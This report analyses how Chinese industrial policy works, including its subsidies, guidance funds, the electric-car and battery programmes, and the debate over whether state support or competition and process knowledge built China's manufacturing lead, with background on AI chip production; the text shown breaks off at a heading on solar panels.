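# Chinese industrial policy, manufacturing competition and the AI race with the United States

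## How Chinese industrial policy works

China has been the world's largest manufacturer since 2010. Its factories account for more than a quarter of world manufacturing value added, which is the value of what factories make minus the cost of the parts and materials they buy, and its firms lead in electric cars, batteries and solar panels. Few people doubt that the government contributed to this, but economists disagree about how much. The answer also matters for the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence, which runs on chips of a kind that Chinese factories still struggle to make. Some analysts make what this report calls the transfer argument, that the capacities behind China's lead in manufacturing will also bring it a lead, or at least parity, in AI hardware. Judging this argument requires knowing what those capacities are, and the state's part in them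 is the easiest to describe.

Industrial policy is whatever a government does to build up chosen industries, with money, rules, land, credit or guaranteed demand. Most governments do some of it, but China does a great deal and in more ways. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, lists eighteen separate instruments, which support industries at stages from laboratory research to the first customer. The present system is fairly recent. For most of the period after 1978, according to the study, growth came from rural enterprises, foreign investment and the reform of state firms, and China became the world's top exporter without a unified industrial strategy.

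### From Beijing to the factory

When the Communist Party's leaders decide that an industry matters, such as electric cars, they write it into a five-year plan, the document that sets the country's economic priorities. Since reforms in 2018 and 2023, they have steered such decisions through Party commissions that sit above the ministries. The ministries then turn the priority into catalogues, roadmaps and numerical targets. The two most important ministries are the National Development and Reform Commission, which does the planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

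Kyle Chan (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes national plans as signals to local governments and firms about where to put their own resources. Local officials have good reason to follow them. Economic growth is still the biggest factor in their chances of promotion, and a city's revenue depends partly on taxes that factories pay, so attracting a car plant helps a mayor with both.

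Chinese cities sometimes bid lavishly for factories. To get the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn to build its first iPhone factory in Zhengzhou, the city offered tax breaks and loans. It also offered to help build the plant and workers' housing, and to help recruit and train the workers. Shanghai won Tesla's first Chinese plant in 2018. Li Qiang, then the city's Party secretary and now China's premier, led the deal for the government.

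State banks then lend to the project, and guidance funds, which are state-backed funds that buy stakes in firms in favoured industries, provide equity. A city's fund usually has to invest inside the city, so a dozen cities may each back their own version of the same plant. Private firms see where the support is going and enter those industries. They make most of the electric cars (BYD, Geely, NIO and XPeng are all private), while state-owned companies dominate electricity, oil and other upstream industries.

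The result is very fast growth in capacity and a lot of waste. In the later stage, known in Chinese as *neijuan* (involution), competition is so intense that firms cut prices and duplicate capacity until few earn a profit. In July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that officials always propose projects in the same fields (AI, computing power, new-energy vehicles) and asked whether every province should be developing them.

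Local development and industry bureaus answer mainly to their own local governments, so provinces do not always do what Beijing wants, and they sometimes have better judgement than the centre. When the carmakers Geely and Chery started in the late 1990s with local backing, the central government regarded them as unauthorised. It gradually accepted them after its own policy of joint ventures between foreign and state-owned carmakers had enriched the foreign companies and produced few independent Chinese brands.

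That history makes Beijing's current tightening of control over local governments risky. In March 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a list of subsidies that local governments may not offer. One of the core aims of the current five-year plan is a "unified national market", meaning one set of rules in place of provincial favouritism. DiPippo and colleagues cite research finding that centralisation under Xi has made local governments comply better and experiment less, at a measurable economic cost. If local rivalry was wasteful but also produced firms like Geely, it is hard to see how Beijing can end the waste without also getting fewer such firms.

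### The instruments

Cash is the simplest form of support. Companies on China's stock exchanges must disclose the grants they receive, and DiPippo and colleagues added these up for 5,377 non-financial firms. The total rose from about ¥80 billion in 2013 to ¥240 billion in 2022, then fell to ¥182 billion in 2025. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce, lists BYD among the 25 largest recipients in 2024.

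The same firms now get more in tax relief, about ¥308 billion in 2025, than in cash. A company that officials certify as a "high and new technology enterprise" pays corporate income tax at 15 per cent instead of the usual 25. Companies can also deduct twice what they spend on research. A firm taxed at the usual rate that spends ¥1 million on research deducts ¥2 million from its taxable profit and saves ¥500,000 in tax, compared with ¥250,000 under a normal deduction.

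The central bank lends to banks at low rates on condition that they lend to sectors it has named. Its quota for this kind of technology lending rose from ¥200 billion in 2022 to ¥1.2 trillion in January 2026. The new quota equals only 0.4 per cent of all outstanding yuan loans but roughly 8 per cent of new corporate lending, which is enough to show bank managers which sectors to favour.

The number of guidance funds grew from fewer than 100 in 2014 to more than 2,100 in 2024, with over ¥13 trillion in commitments, about half of which they have invested. The best known is the national chip fund, or Big Fund, which raised ¥139 billion in 2014, ¥200 billion in 2019 and ¥344 billion in 2024. Many local funds act more like cautious lenders than investors. More than half have used contracts that require a start-up to buy back its shares if it misses a revenue or listing target. The typical fund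 runs for six or seven years, but a firm developing difficult technology may need twelve to fifteen. In 2022 investigators accused Big Fund managers of embezzlement and of steering billions to favoured firms.

Local governments control the supply of building land and sell it to factories at low prices. Economists at the International Monetary Fund, cited by DiPippo and colleagues, compared plots that manufacturers bought between 2010 and 2023 with plots that other buyers bought within a kilometre at about the same time. The manufacturers paid roughly two-thirds less. That figure probably overstates the subsidy, because some of the gap is presumably the value of permission to build flats or shops, which factory owners do not get.

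The government also favours Chinese products when it buys. Under September 2025 rules, government tenders treat the price of a Chinese-made product as 20 per cent lower than it is, so a ¥120 bid counts as ¥96 and beats a ¥100 bid for a foreign-made rival. State-owned companies must consider newly developed Chinese machinery on equal terms with established brands, and the central government pays most of the premium for insurance against the machinery's failure. These policies may help a firm with an untried product more than a grant would, because they supply its first buyer.

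Local-content requirements oblige manufacturers to buy parts inside the country, sometimes through informal pressure rather than a written quota. Shanghai's government pressed Tesla to work with Chinese suppliers, and in 2022 a Tesla executive said that over 95 per cent of the Shanghai plant's supply chain was local. Tesla also had commercial reasons to buy nearby. The suppliers learned from Tesla. It developed a giant aluminium-casting machine with China's LK Group, and Chinese carmakers soon installed similar machines, some of them from LK.

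The "Little Giants" programme selects small and medium-sized firms for government support. Since 2018 the industry ministry has awarded the title to firms with deep expertise in a narrow product, such as a component or a specialised machine. About 14,600 firms held it by late 2024, against a target of 10,000, and nearly nine in ten were manufacturers. The title brings easier credit, tax incentives, equity investment and priority in public purchasing. Local officials put the number of firms ahead of their quality, and in early 2026 the government raised the entry requirements and capped how many firms each province may nominate.

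Local governments once got much of their revenue from land sales, which collapsed with the property market after 2020. Officials therefore rely more on mandates, credit and tax rules, which move the cost of industrial policy from the budget to banks, state companies and other buyers. This makes the total cost hard to measure, and estimates range from 1.7 per cent of GDP in 2019 to about 4 per cent in 2023.

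### The plans, 2006 to 2026

The modern series of plans began in 2006 with a science and technology programme that ran to 2020. Under the slogan "indigenous innovation", the government launched sixteen megaprojects in fields including semiconductors, nuclear power and broadband. At that stage, innovation mostly meant adopting foreign technology and learning to make it at home.

In October 2010 the State Council named seven "strategic emerging industries": next-generation information technology, biotechnology, new energy, new-energy vehicles, high-end equipment, new materials, and energy saving with environmental protection. It set targets for how much they should add to GDP. The timing helped the policy because local governments had built up large borrowing vehicles during the stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis and were already investing heavily.

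Made in China 2025 followed in May 2015. *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists its ten sectors: advanced information technology, machine tools and robotics, aerospace, ships and marine equipment, railways, new-energy vehicles, power equipment, farm machinery, new materials, and medicines and medical devices. A companion roadmap, the "Green Book", gave targets for replacing foreign suppliers. The year 2025 was only a first milestone. According to ISDP's *Made in China 2025*, the programme's long-range aim is for China to be a global manufacturing powerhouse by 2049. China reached many of the targets but missed others, including those for high-end chips.

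Foreign governments had also read the roadmap, and their reaction changed the purpose of the policy. In 2018 the United States barred its firms from selling components to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, and it later restricted Huawei's access to chips. Beijing had long wanted self-reliance, and these restrictions made it urgent. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 put scientific and technological self-reliance first among its economic goals.

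The 15th Five-Year Plan, approved by the legislature in March 2026 and running to 2030, puts manufacturing and a "modernized industrial system" first, with science as the means. The planners promise "extraordinary measures" for technologies where China still depends on foreigners. They list integrated circuits (chips) first, followed by machine tools, precision instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Chips are also among ten "new industry tracks" for special cultivation, as is embodied AI, AI that controls physical machines such as robots.

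Boullenois and colleagues counted four mentions of artificial intelligence in the plan for 2016–2020, six in the next plan and 52 in the current one. Word counts are crude, and officials like to repeat fashionable phrases, but local governments were moving in the same direction. They issued two policies with AI in the title in 2016, 235 in 2024 and 584 in 2025. If AI follows the same pattern as electric cars, this is the start of a rush into the industry.

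### How much China makes

China has ranked first in manufacturing for fifteen straight years, the industry minister said in September 2025, according to Xinhua's *China drives over 30 pct of global manufacturing growth during 2021-2025* (2025). China's share of world manufacturing value added rose from 9 per cent in 2004 to 26 per cent in 2015 and 27 per cent in 2024, according to World Bank figures reported by the trade-news site Opportimes (2025). The Chinese Academy of Engineering put the 2024 share at 27.71 per cent, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported. Manufacturing output rose from $3.2 trillion in 2015 to over $4.6 trillion in 2024, nearly 60 per cent more than the United States produced, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Made in China 2025* (2026).

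At first glance, these numbers weaken the case for giving Made in China 2025 credit for China's rise, because nearly all of the increase came before the plan. The share reached 30 per cent in 2021 and 2022 and has slipped since.

Part of the explanation is that the share is measured by value, and Chinese goods have been getting cheaper. Factory prices in China fell from September 2022 until at least February 2026, while the yuan weakened. For products with data on both value and physical volume, Boullenois and colleagues found that China's average share of world exports grew by about two percentage points in value and about five in volume between 2019 and 2024.

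They also counted the products for which China supplies more than half of world exports, using detailed customs categories. By volume, there were 192 in 2021 and 315 in 2024. (One passage of their study swaps these figures with the smaller ones for a 70 per cent threshold. That must be an error, since every product above 70 per cent is also above 50, and their summary matches the figures to the correct thresholds.) The count is a lower bound, because many categories have no volume data. The newer gains are less in consumer goods than in chemicals, components and machines, which factories in other countries need to run.

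### What AI hardware consists of

AI hardware is the equipment that AI models run on, and compute is the total calculating capacity it provides for training and running them. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The H100, a chip that the American firm Nvidia released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in the number format common in training. In principle, 100,000 H100s could do nearly 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, but in practice they manage perhaps a third of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A developer needs a large amount of compute to train a model, and more whenever anyone uses it.

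The H100 is an AI accelerator, a chip built for the calculations that AI models require. The first step in producing it is design, which means arranging tens of billions of transistors and writing the software that lets programmers use the chip. Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no chip factory. Its main Chinese counterpart is Huawei, whose accelerators are called Ascend.

Fabrication is the making of the chip itself. A factory uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, then etches it, and repeats this for dozens of layers. Finer patterns fit in more transistors and use less power per calculation. The finest need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Chan notes that Chinese manufacturers have had to look for workarounds, including inventive uses of older deep-ultraviolet machines. Yield is the share of chips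 on a wafer that work. A wafer holds about sixty of the largest accelerators, so at a yield of 50 per cent the factory gets thirty, and each costs twice as much as it would if all sixty worked.

AI accelerators can't run at full speed if data reaches them slowly, so they rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make nearly all of it. Packaging is the step that mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring between them. It used to be a cheap part of chipmaking, but for AI chips it is difficult enough to hold up production.

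Finished accelerators go into servers, often eight to a machine. Data centres house these servers and supply their power and cooling, and fast network links join thousands of them so that they can work on one model together. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a hundred thousand can draw 70 megawatts, and the other electronics and cooling can double that figure. Less efficient chips need more electricity for the same compute, so the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have been cutting power costs for data centres that use Chinese AI chips.

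## The view that the state built the lead

Many American analysts think the Chinese government built the country's manufacturing lead by choosing industries, paying for their growth and keeping foreign rivals out of the home market until Chinese firms could beat them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress on China, takes this view in *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report. The chapter attributes China's success largely to subsidies, state coordination and other nonmarket practices, especially in the early years of a new product.

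The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants a more active American technology policy, goes further. In *Targeted Pressure*, written for ITIF, Long and Ostertag (2026) blame "unfair Chinese policies and practices, not market-based competition" for the loss of manufacturing in other countries. They admit that they lack the data to prove causes, and much of their evidence is that Chinese exports rose while American exports stagnated.

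*Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025) gives a more qualified version of this view. It found that Chinese firms took market share from foreign ones in every sector of the plan, but in most sectors still trailed foreign companies in global revenue and in the most advanced technology. Rhodium Group produced the study for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby with an interest in the answer because many American firms compete with subsidised Chinese ones. The Chamber was more emphatic in its preface to the later study by Boullenois and colleagues, where it wrote that China's results had tracked its ambitions "to a striking degree".

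### Choosing electric cars

Electric cars are the best example for this view, because the industry barely existed when the government chose it. In 2000, Chinese research on lithium-ion batteries was about ten years behind Japan's, and within five years the gap was under two years. According to *How China Beat the US in Electric Vehicle Manufacturing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, this was mainly due to the 863 Program, a state research scheme, and to two developments that were not the government's own work: the growth of consumer electronics in China and the rise of BYD, a private maker of batteries for consumer products that moved into cars in 2003.

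The five-year plan that began in 2001 made electric vehicles a priority for research. Wan Gang, an engineer who had worked for Volkswagen-Audi in Germany, did most to turn this research priority into a commercial one after he became minister of science and technology in 2007. According to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in the Electric Vehicle and Battery Industries?* (2024), Wan convinced China's leaders that their carmakers were unlikely to catch up in petrol engines, where foreign firms had decades of experience, but could leap ahead in electric cars. The leaders also wanted to import less oil. Bill Russo, a former Chrysler executive who now analyses the Chinese car industry, ranks energy security as the main motive and competitiveness second.

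The policies' success also depended on luck. In testimony to the Commission, Mazzocco (2023), a researcher at CSIS, called their timing crucial because they coincided with better batteries and drivers' growing willingness to buy electric cars. Many established carmakers dismissed the technology until recently, so Chinese firms faced less competition.

### Finding the first buyers

In 2009 the government pledged ¥10 billion to the industry over three years and began subsidising purchases for public fleets in 13 cities. Fleets were a sensible place to start because few private drivers wanted the electric vehicles of that time, which were expensive and had short ranges, but a city could tell its own departments what to buy. In 2014 Beijing set a quota of 30 per cent electric vehicles by 2016 for central government, some cities and other public bodies, and later raised it to 50 per cent. By the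 end of 2020, public bodies had bought more than 550,000 electric vehicles.

Rebates for private buyers began in 2010 and went national in 2013. They made up 62 per cent of all support for the industry up to 2017 and covered as much as 40 per cent of a car's price. Local governments added their own rebates but often refused to pay them on cars from other provinces.

Some of the most useful measures cost the national budget nothing. In Shanghai, a driver who wants a petrol car has to buy a licence plate at auction, usually for tens of thousands of yuan, but for years the city gave away plates for electric cars. Many cities also exempted electric cars from the rules that keep some cars off the road on certain days, let them use bus lanes and gave them free parking. From 2018, a national rule required carmakers to make a set proportion of their output electric. Carmakers that exceeded the quota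 earned credits they could sell to those that fell short, and these sales brought in billions for firms such as BYD and Tesla.

The government also paid for charging points, so that drivers and private charging firms would not each wait for the other to act first. By 2022 China had about a million public chargers, 51 per cent of the world's total. In several cities nearly every electric-car driver could reach one within 20 minutes, though motorways were poorly served.

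### Shutting out Korean batteries

The battery accounts for about 40 per cent of an electric car's value. In 2015, South Korean and Japanese firms made batteries more efficiently than Chinese firms did. That year the industry ministry published standards for car batteries and a list of approved makers. From January 2016, a car qualified for the subsidy only if its battery came from a maker on the list. The final list included 57 suppliers but none of the leading foreign ones, according to SMM's *China to open auto battery market to foreign suppliers* (2019).

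South Korea's LG opened a battery factory in Nanjing in 2015 that could supply more than 100,000 electric cars. Quartz's *China ends policy steering EV makers to local battery firms* reports that the factory never got onto the list and that LG sold it to Geely in 2017. Argus Media's *China keeps EV sector shut for Korean battery producers* reports that the ministry later refused subsidies for five car models, four with LG batteries and one with Samsung's. The subsidies cut prices by up to 40 per cent, and few buyers would give that up to get a Korean battery, so the ministry had no need to ban them.

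*Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), a study of electric-car sales in 13 countries, found that Chinese suppliers' share of the batteries in electric cars sold in China rose from below 70 per cent in 2016 to nearly 90 per cent in 2019. BYD and CATL, the two largest Chinese suppliers, gained production experience much faster than their main foreign rivals. The Chinese share at home fell after the ministry scrapped the list on 21 June 2019, but by then Chinese batteries were selling abroad. The proportion of electric models outside China that used them rose from almost nothing in 2016 to 4 per cent in 2019 and 11 per cent in 2020, according to Stanford SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary of the same research.

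Even China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that the list had helped local battery makers grow. In 2024 Chinese firms supplied over 70 per cent of the battery capacity in the world's new electric cars, with CATL alone at 38 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Battery Installations in New EVs Grew 22% YoY in 2024* (2025).

The government also used eligibility for the subsidy to get technology. In 2011 it refused to let General Motors' plug-in Chevrolet Volt qualify for subsidies of up to $19,300 a car unless the company gave the engineering secrets of one of the car's three main technologies to a joint venture with a Chinese carmaker. ITIF lists state-backed theft of trade secrets as another cause. It cites a 2023 lawsuit by Tesla against a Chinese parts maker and a 2024 guilty plea by a man who had conspired to sell a US-based company's battery secrets, but neither case shows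 how much of the Chinese lead came from theft.

### Cities as shareholders

NIO, a private maker of expensive electric cars, nearly ran out of cash in 2020. The city of Hefei bought a stake in its core business. ITIF puts the stake at 24 per cent for $1 billion, while CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024) puts it at 17 per cent for ¥5 billion. A state-controlled bank led other lenders in providing another $1.6 billion. NIO took over a plant in Hefei that had made its cars under contract. The city sold most of its stake in 2022. NIO was still losing about $35,000 for each car it sold in the spring of 2023.

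Other cities did similar things on a smaller scale, offering nearly free land and loans at close to zero interest. In 2022 the car industry borrowed at about 2 per cent, half the average rate for business loans. ITIF complains that firms on such terms can sell below cost for years and still grow, which a foreign competitor that has to earn a market return can't do.

### What it cost

Scott Kennedy of CSIS estimated that government support for electric cars totaled $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023, which is the figure usually cited. The table shows it alongside the Chinese carmakers' association's sales count, which includes plug-in hybrids and exports.

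| Period | Support in the period | Average per year | Electric vehicles sold in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2017 | $60.7 billion | $6.7 billion | 0.78 million |
| 2018–2020 | $49 billion | $16 billion | 1.4 million |
| 2021–2023 | $121 billion | $40 billion | 9.5 million |

Kennedy added up buyer rebates, the exemption of electric cars from a 10 per cent sales tax, spending on charging points, research programmes and public purchases. His estimate may be too high in places. China's tax office reported much smaller sales-tax exemptions for 2022 and 2023 than he did, and its figures would lower his total to about $191 billion. He also counts an estimated $18 billion of public purchases as support, although the buyers got vehicles for their money. But he leaves out cheap land, electricity and credit, stakes held by cities such as Hefei, and subsidies to battery makers, and he thinks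 that these and some local rebates could rival the amount he counted. Subsidies to the battery maker CATL rose from $77 million in 2018 to $809 million in 2023.

The government cut the national rebate in 2022 and ended it in 2023, but it kept the sales-tax exemption, which Kennedy estimates was worth $39.6 billion in 2023. Support per vehicle still fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023, less than the $7,500 credit that some American buyers could then get. Support also fell as a share of the industry's sales, from over 40 per cent in the early years to 11.4 per cent.

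Sales kept growing. Made in China 2025 envisaged about three million electric vehicles a year by 2025, and the industry passed that number in 2021. In 2024 China made 70 per cent of the world's electric vehicles, according to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. That share includes cars from foreign-owned plants such as Tesla's in Shanghai.

### Why support can matter more than its cash value

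Subsidies alone do not seem to explain China's lead, because Europe's have at times been nearly as large. MIT's research centre for energy and environmental policy (CEEPR, 2025) found that Europe nearly matched China's subsidies for electric cars and batteries in 2021. In 2023, when spending peaked in both places, China spent only $10 billion more. Defenders of the state-led view reply that Chinese support came earlier and changed how much risk firms were willing to take.

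It did so partly by making entry cheaper. Suppose a battery plant costs ¥1 billion and has an even chance of failing and being worth nothing. Investors who pay the full cost will go ahead only if success would bring them more than ¥2 billion. If the city covers half the cost with land and grants, they need only ¥1 billion. This support makes many projects that would otherwise look foolish seem reasonable, so more firms will try them. A place in the five-year plan lowers the risk further, even before any money arrives.

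The argument from guaranteed demand is that a government can make a new product cheaper by ensuring that it sells. A new product is expensive because few factories make it and they have little practice, and few factories make it because it is too expensive to sell. A government can break this circle by buying the product itself or paying others to buy it. According to the current version of the study by Barwick and colleagues, batteries got 9.2 per cent cheaper each time a supplier doubled its cumulative output.

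They used a model to estimate how many electric cars the 13 countries would have bought between 2013 and 2020 without subsidies or this learning. Subsidies alone would have added 0.83 million sales and learning alone 2.83 million. Together they added 6.06 million, which is 2.4 million more than the sum of the separate effects, because each subsidised car also made later cars cheaper. These are simulations, and the researchers had to infer battery costs from car prices because suppliers keep their costs secret. But it is hard to doubt the basic mechanism, by which a rebate on one car also helps to sell later ones.

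Who benefits from subsidies depends on who makes the batteries. Barwick and colleagues estimate that Europe kept only 26 per cent of the worldwide gains from its own subsidies, partly because Europeans bought many imported cars. China kept about 93 per cent, since it imported few electric cars and most of its carmakers bought Chinese batteries. This largely explains how similar sums could have such different results, and why protection matters so much to the state-led view.

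The infant-industry argument is also about protection. Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, made it in 1791 on behalf of American factories. A new industry may be unable to compete only because its foreign rivals started earlier. If the government protects it for a while, it may gain enough experience to survive on its own. Economists usually accept this in principle, provided that the protection is temporary and the later gains outweigh what consumers lose in the meantime.

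They also ask why private investors would not cover the early losses themselves if the industry is going to be so profitable later. For batteries, a good answer is that CATL captures only about 22 per cent of the total benefit from its own learning, by the estimate of Barwick and colleagues. The rest goes to carmakers, drivers and others, so investors who look only at CATL's profits will invest too little. The same applies to a loss-making carmaker like NIO, whose engineers and suppliers keep what they have learned even if its shareholders never see a profit.

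The approved-battery list comes close to a test of the infant-industry argument, and the result is mixed. The list moved production from more efficient Korean and Japanese firms to Chinese ones whose costs were higher at the time. Chinese drivers paid more for their cars, and Chinese carmakers lost at first but gained later. China gained overall because the list was in force when battery makers had the most to learn. The researchers estimate that China would have lost more than it gained if the ministry had imposed the list five years later.

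This supports the claim that the state helped to build the battery industry, and it comes from economists who do not object to Chinese competition. But the same policy would have failed with slightly different timing, and there is little sign that the ministry knew in 2015 how much battery makers would learn as they produced more.

### Failed firms and self-made leaders

The main objection is that the government backed many firms that failed and that some of the successful ones owed it little. China had over 400 makers of electric vehicles in 2018 and more than 100 brands in 2024, and the consultancy AlixPartners expects only 15 to remain by 2030. Many of the firms that local governments supported never put a car into production. The Commission itself cites a study of listed companies in which direct subsidies did little for productivity and seemed to go to the less productive firms.

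BYD received $0.92 billion in direct subsidies between 2017 and 2022, roughly $150 million a year, but spent $5.5 billion on research and development in 2023. Li Auto, another successful carmaker, had backing from the internet companies Meituan and ByteDance. Independent private firms have outperformed the joint ventures that Beijing set up to acquire foreign technology.

The Commission argues that the failures were part of the method. Officials did not need to know which firm would win. They drew in many firms, let them compete for customers and support, and withdrew help from those that fell behind. The survivors were strong enough to compete anywhere. The process wasted capital, but China's leaders cared more about building an industry than about using capital efficiently.

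This is a fair description of the result, but it gives officials too much credit for the design. Cities often kept supporting their own carmakers long after those companies had fallen behind. Kennedy, who on balance sides with the critics of Chinese subsidies, thinks the industry's excess is unlikely to be part of a plan for global domination. He sees it as a by-product of a system in which support lasts too long and spreads too widely.

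The reply about the leading firms is stronger. Direct subsidies were a small part of what BYD got from the state. Purchase subsidies for its cars came to another $4.2 billion in the same years, and BYD also had a place on the battery list and surplus credits to sell. Li Auto's customers could use public chargers and buy without sales tax even if the company never received a grant. A firm's accounts are therefore a poor guide to how much the government helped it. But this help doesn't show that the government made BYD good at building cars, since more than a hundred other brands had access to many of the same advantages.

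Similar support produced much less in other industries, which is a harder problem for the state-led view. Kennedy's *The Power of Innovation* (2026) classes electric vehicles as a success and commercial aircraft and advanced semiconductors as failures, although the government has backed all three for years. The European Chamber of Commerce in China found that China had clear technological leadership in only three of ten strategic sectors (shipbuilding, high-speed rail and electric cars), NBC Connecticut reported.

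Boullenois, Black and Rosen found that Chinese firms advanced most in industries with at least one of three features: a need for a lot of capital, a large home market (often with state support), or no established world leader because the industry was too new. Electric cars had all three. But aircraft also need a lot of capital, and China is one of the largest markets for them, so those two features can't be enough. The lack of an established leader seems to have mattered most.

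High-speed rail is an exception, because Siemens, Alstom, Kawasaki and Bombardier were well ahead when China began to build its network. Between 2004 and 2006 the government made foreign bidders work with Chinese manufacturers and share their technology, and by 2009 the Chinese firms had about 85 per cent of the home market. That method works only as long as the leading firms are willing to trade what they know for sales in China and their governments allow it.

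## The view that competition and know-how built the lead

Other analysts think subsidies were a smaller part of the reason for China's lead. They argue that Chinese firms became good at manufacturing because they had to compete with one another for customers, and because they could draw on suppliers, electricity, transport and experienced workers that firms elsewhere lacked. Dan Wang, a research fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Arthur Kroeber, founder of the consultancy Gavekal Dragonomics, make this case most fully in *The Real China Model* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs. They accept that the government spent one to two per cent of GDP a year on its chosen industries and helped firms copy or steal foreign technology. But they think the money worked because the state had also built "deep infrastructure", the physical systems and human expertise that make efficient production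 possible.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*, Kroeber compares the Chinese government to a giant venture-capital fund, which backs many companies in the expectation that a few successes will pay for the failures. In his view, officials chose obvious industries, such as semiconductors and industrial automation, without any special gift for prediction, and then kept funding them for years without a return. When the interviewer asked how much of the $200–300 billion for electric cars had been necessary, Kroeber cited the old line about advertising that half of it works but nobody knows which half.

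### Rivals at home and abroad

Firms that their governments fund and protect often become lazy. Kroeber thinks China avoided this partly by pushing firms to export. A company that sells only at home can keep its market share by cultivating officials, but an exporter can't do that in every country it sells to, so it has to keep up with the best foreign products. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan developed under the same pressure.

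He adds that China, unlike Japan, let strong foreign companies into its home market. Chinese carmakers learned from Tesla's Shanghai plant, for example, that design was their weak point, and they hired German designers. This argument fits cars better than batteries, since the government's approved list shut out the leading Korean battery makers for three and a half years.

Parts of the government competed too. *China's EV success was built on more than government intervention*, published in Pearls and Irritations, credits competing central agencies, local governments and capital markets, which together let private firms challenge the state-owned and multinational carmakers. Companies without support from the central government could seek it from provincial governments, as Geely and Chery did.

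Competition leaves firms little money to waste. In 2023, industrial companies with more than ¥20 million in revenue spent about ¥93.50 of every ¥100 in revenue on costs and expenses, according to *What the West gets wrong about Chinese manufacturing* (Rivaton, 2026).

### Power, suppliers and skills

Kroeber thinks China succeeded less by picking the right industries than by building things that every industry needs. His main example is electricity. In the early 2000s power shortages were stopping factories, so the government built more power stations, most of them coal-fired. High-speed trains and electric cars later gave it reasons to build more, and worries about pollution and imported fuel pushed it towards wind and solar. Nobody planned this sequence. Over 25 years China has added, on average, the equivalent of Britain's whole power supply every year, according to Wang and Kroeber, and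 electricity now covers nearly 30 per cent of its energy use, compared with 22 per cent in the United States. A power station is useful to whichever industry succeeds, so building one avoids the risk of losing money by backing the wrong industry.

The supplier networks are harder to see from abroad because most of the firms are tiny. Rivaton, who runs a European technology company, counts 4.1 million manufacturing firms at the end of 2023. Of these, 3.6 million had less than ¥20 million in annual revenue, most had about ten employees, and few received subsidies. About 58 per cent are still only planning to use digital technology in production. The firms' strength comes from being close together, in thousands of regional clusters where dozens of firms make similar components, each with slightly different skills and customers. A manufacturer that needs a new part can try several suppliers within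 days, and if one goes bankrupt, another can take over.

This helps explain how newcomers get started so quickly. According to *Beyond subsidies* (Fan, 2026), most of the main suppliers of Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, are Chinese, and only about 20 per cent of its components are foreign. Large firms can also make parts themselves. Rhodium Group, cited by China Daily, attributes barely 5 per cent of BYD's cost advantage to subsidies and far more to the parts BYD makes itself.

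Wang and Kroeber think the country's greatest economic asset may be what they call process knowledge. This is practical skill at making things, which people gain by doing the work and can't get from a manual. An engineer with process knowledge can tell, for example, which small change in an oven's temperature will cut the number of cracked cells. The skill also moves between industries. A worker in Shenzhen may assemble iPhones one year and Huawei phones the next, then go on to drones or car batteries. Wang and Kroeber put the industrial workforce at more than 70 million. (Rivaton's figure is 105 million, presumably because he includes the smallest firms.)

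Chinese universities supply the engineers, awarding more than 5.2 million bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics between 2020 and 2022, about two in five of all bachelor's degrees, according to Fan. The government has also tried to make finance less attractive to these graduates, with tighter regulation and pay cuts at some state-linked institutions. Fan cites the economist Yao Yang of Peking University, who sees this as an attempt to move talent into manufacturing.

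Wang and Kroeber admit that process knowledge is hard to measure. This weakens their argument, because it is easy to credit a skilled workforce after an industry has succeeded. The same country, with the same engineers, has so far failed to build a competitive airliner or catch up in advanced chips. Skill at assembling phones presumably helps with drones and batteries because the work is similar, and helps much less with jet engines.

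### The learning curve

One way to measure this kind of skill indirectly is to look at how costs fall as an industry gains experience. Engineers noticed in American aircraft factories before the Second World War that each doubling of cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, cut the labour needed per aeroplane by a roughly constant percentage. The same pattern turned up later in many other industries. The usual formula is

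C(Q) = C0 × (Q/Q0)^(−b)

Here C0 is the cost of a unit when cumulative output is Q0, and C(Q) is the cost when it reaches Q. The number b measures how quickly costs fall as cumulative output grows. When cumulative output doubles, Q/Q0 equals 2, so the cost is 2^(−b) times what it was. The learning rate is the fraction saved at each doubling, or 1 − 2^(−b).

A learning rate of 20 per cent corresponds to a b of about 0.32. A panel that costs $1.00 at the start costs 80 cents after one doubling and 64 cents after two. After ten doublings, when the industry has made 1,024 times as much as at the start, it costs 0.8^10, or about 11 cents. At the 9.2 per cent that Barwick and colleagues estimated for car batteries, ten doublings would leave the cost at 38 cents.

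The formula favours whoever grows fastest. A young industry doubles its cumulative output quickly because it has made little so far, while an old one may need decades. The output of Chinese solar firms grew by 76 per cent a year from 2004 to 2013, according to *Ray of Hope* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, annual output doubles about every 15 months.

Learning curves describe a pattern but do not prove its cause. Costs may fall because workers gain experience, but also because factories get bigger, materials get cheaper or laboratories find a better design. Lower costs can also lead to more production, since cheaper products sell more. Economists therefore disagree about how much a government could gain just by making a factory produce more.

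### How China came to dominate solar panels

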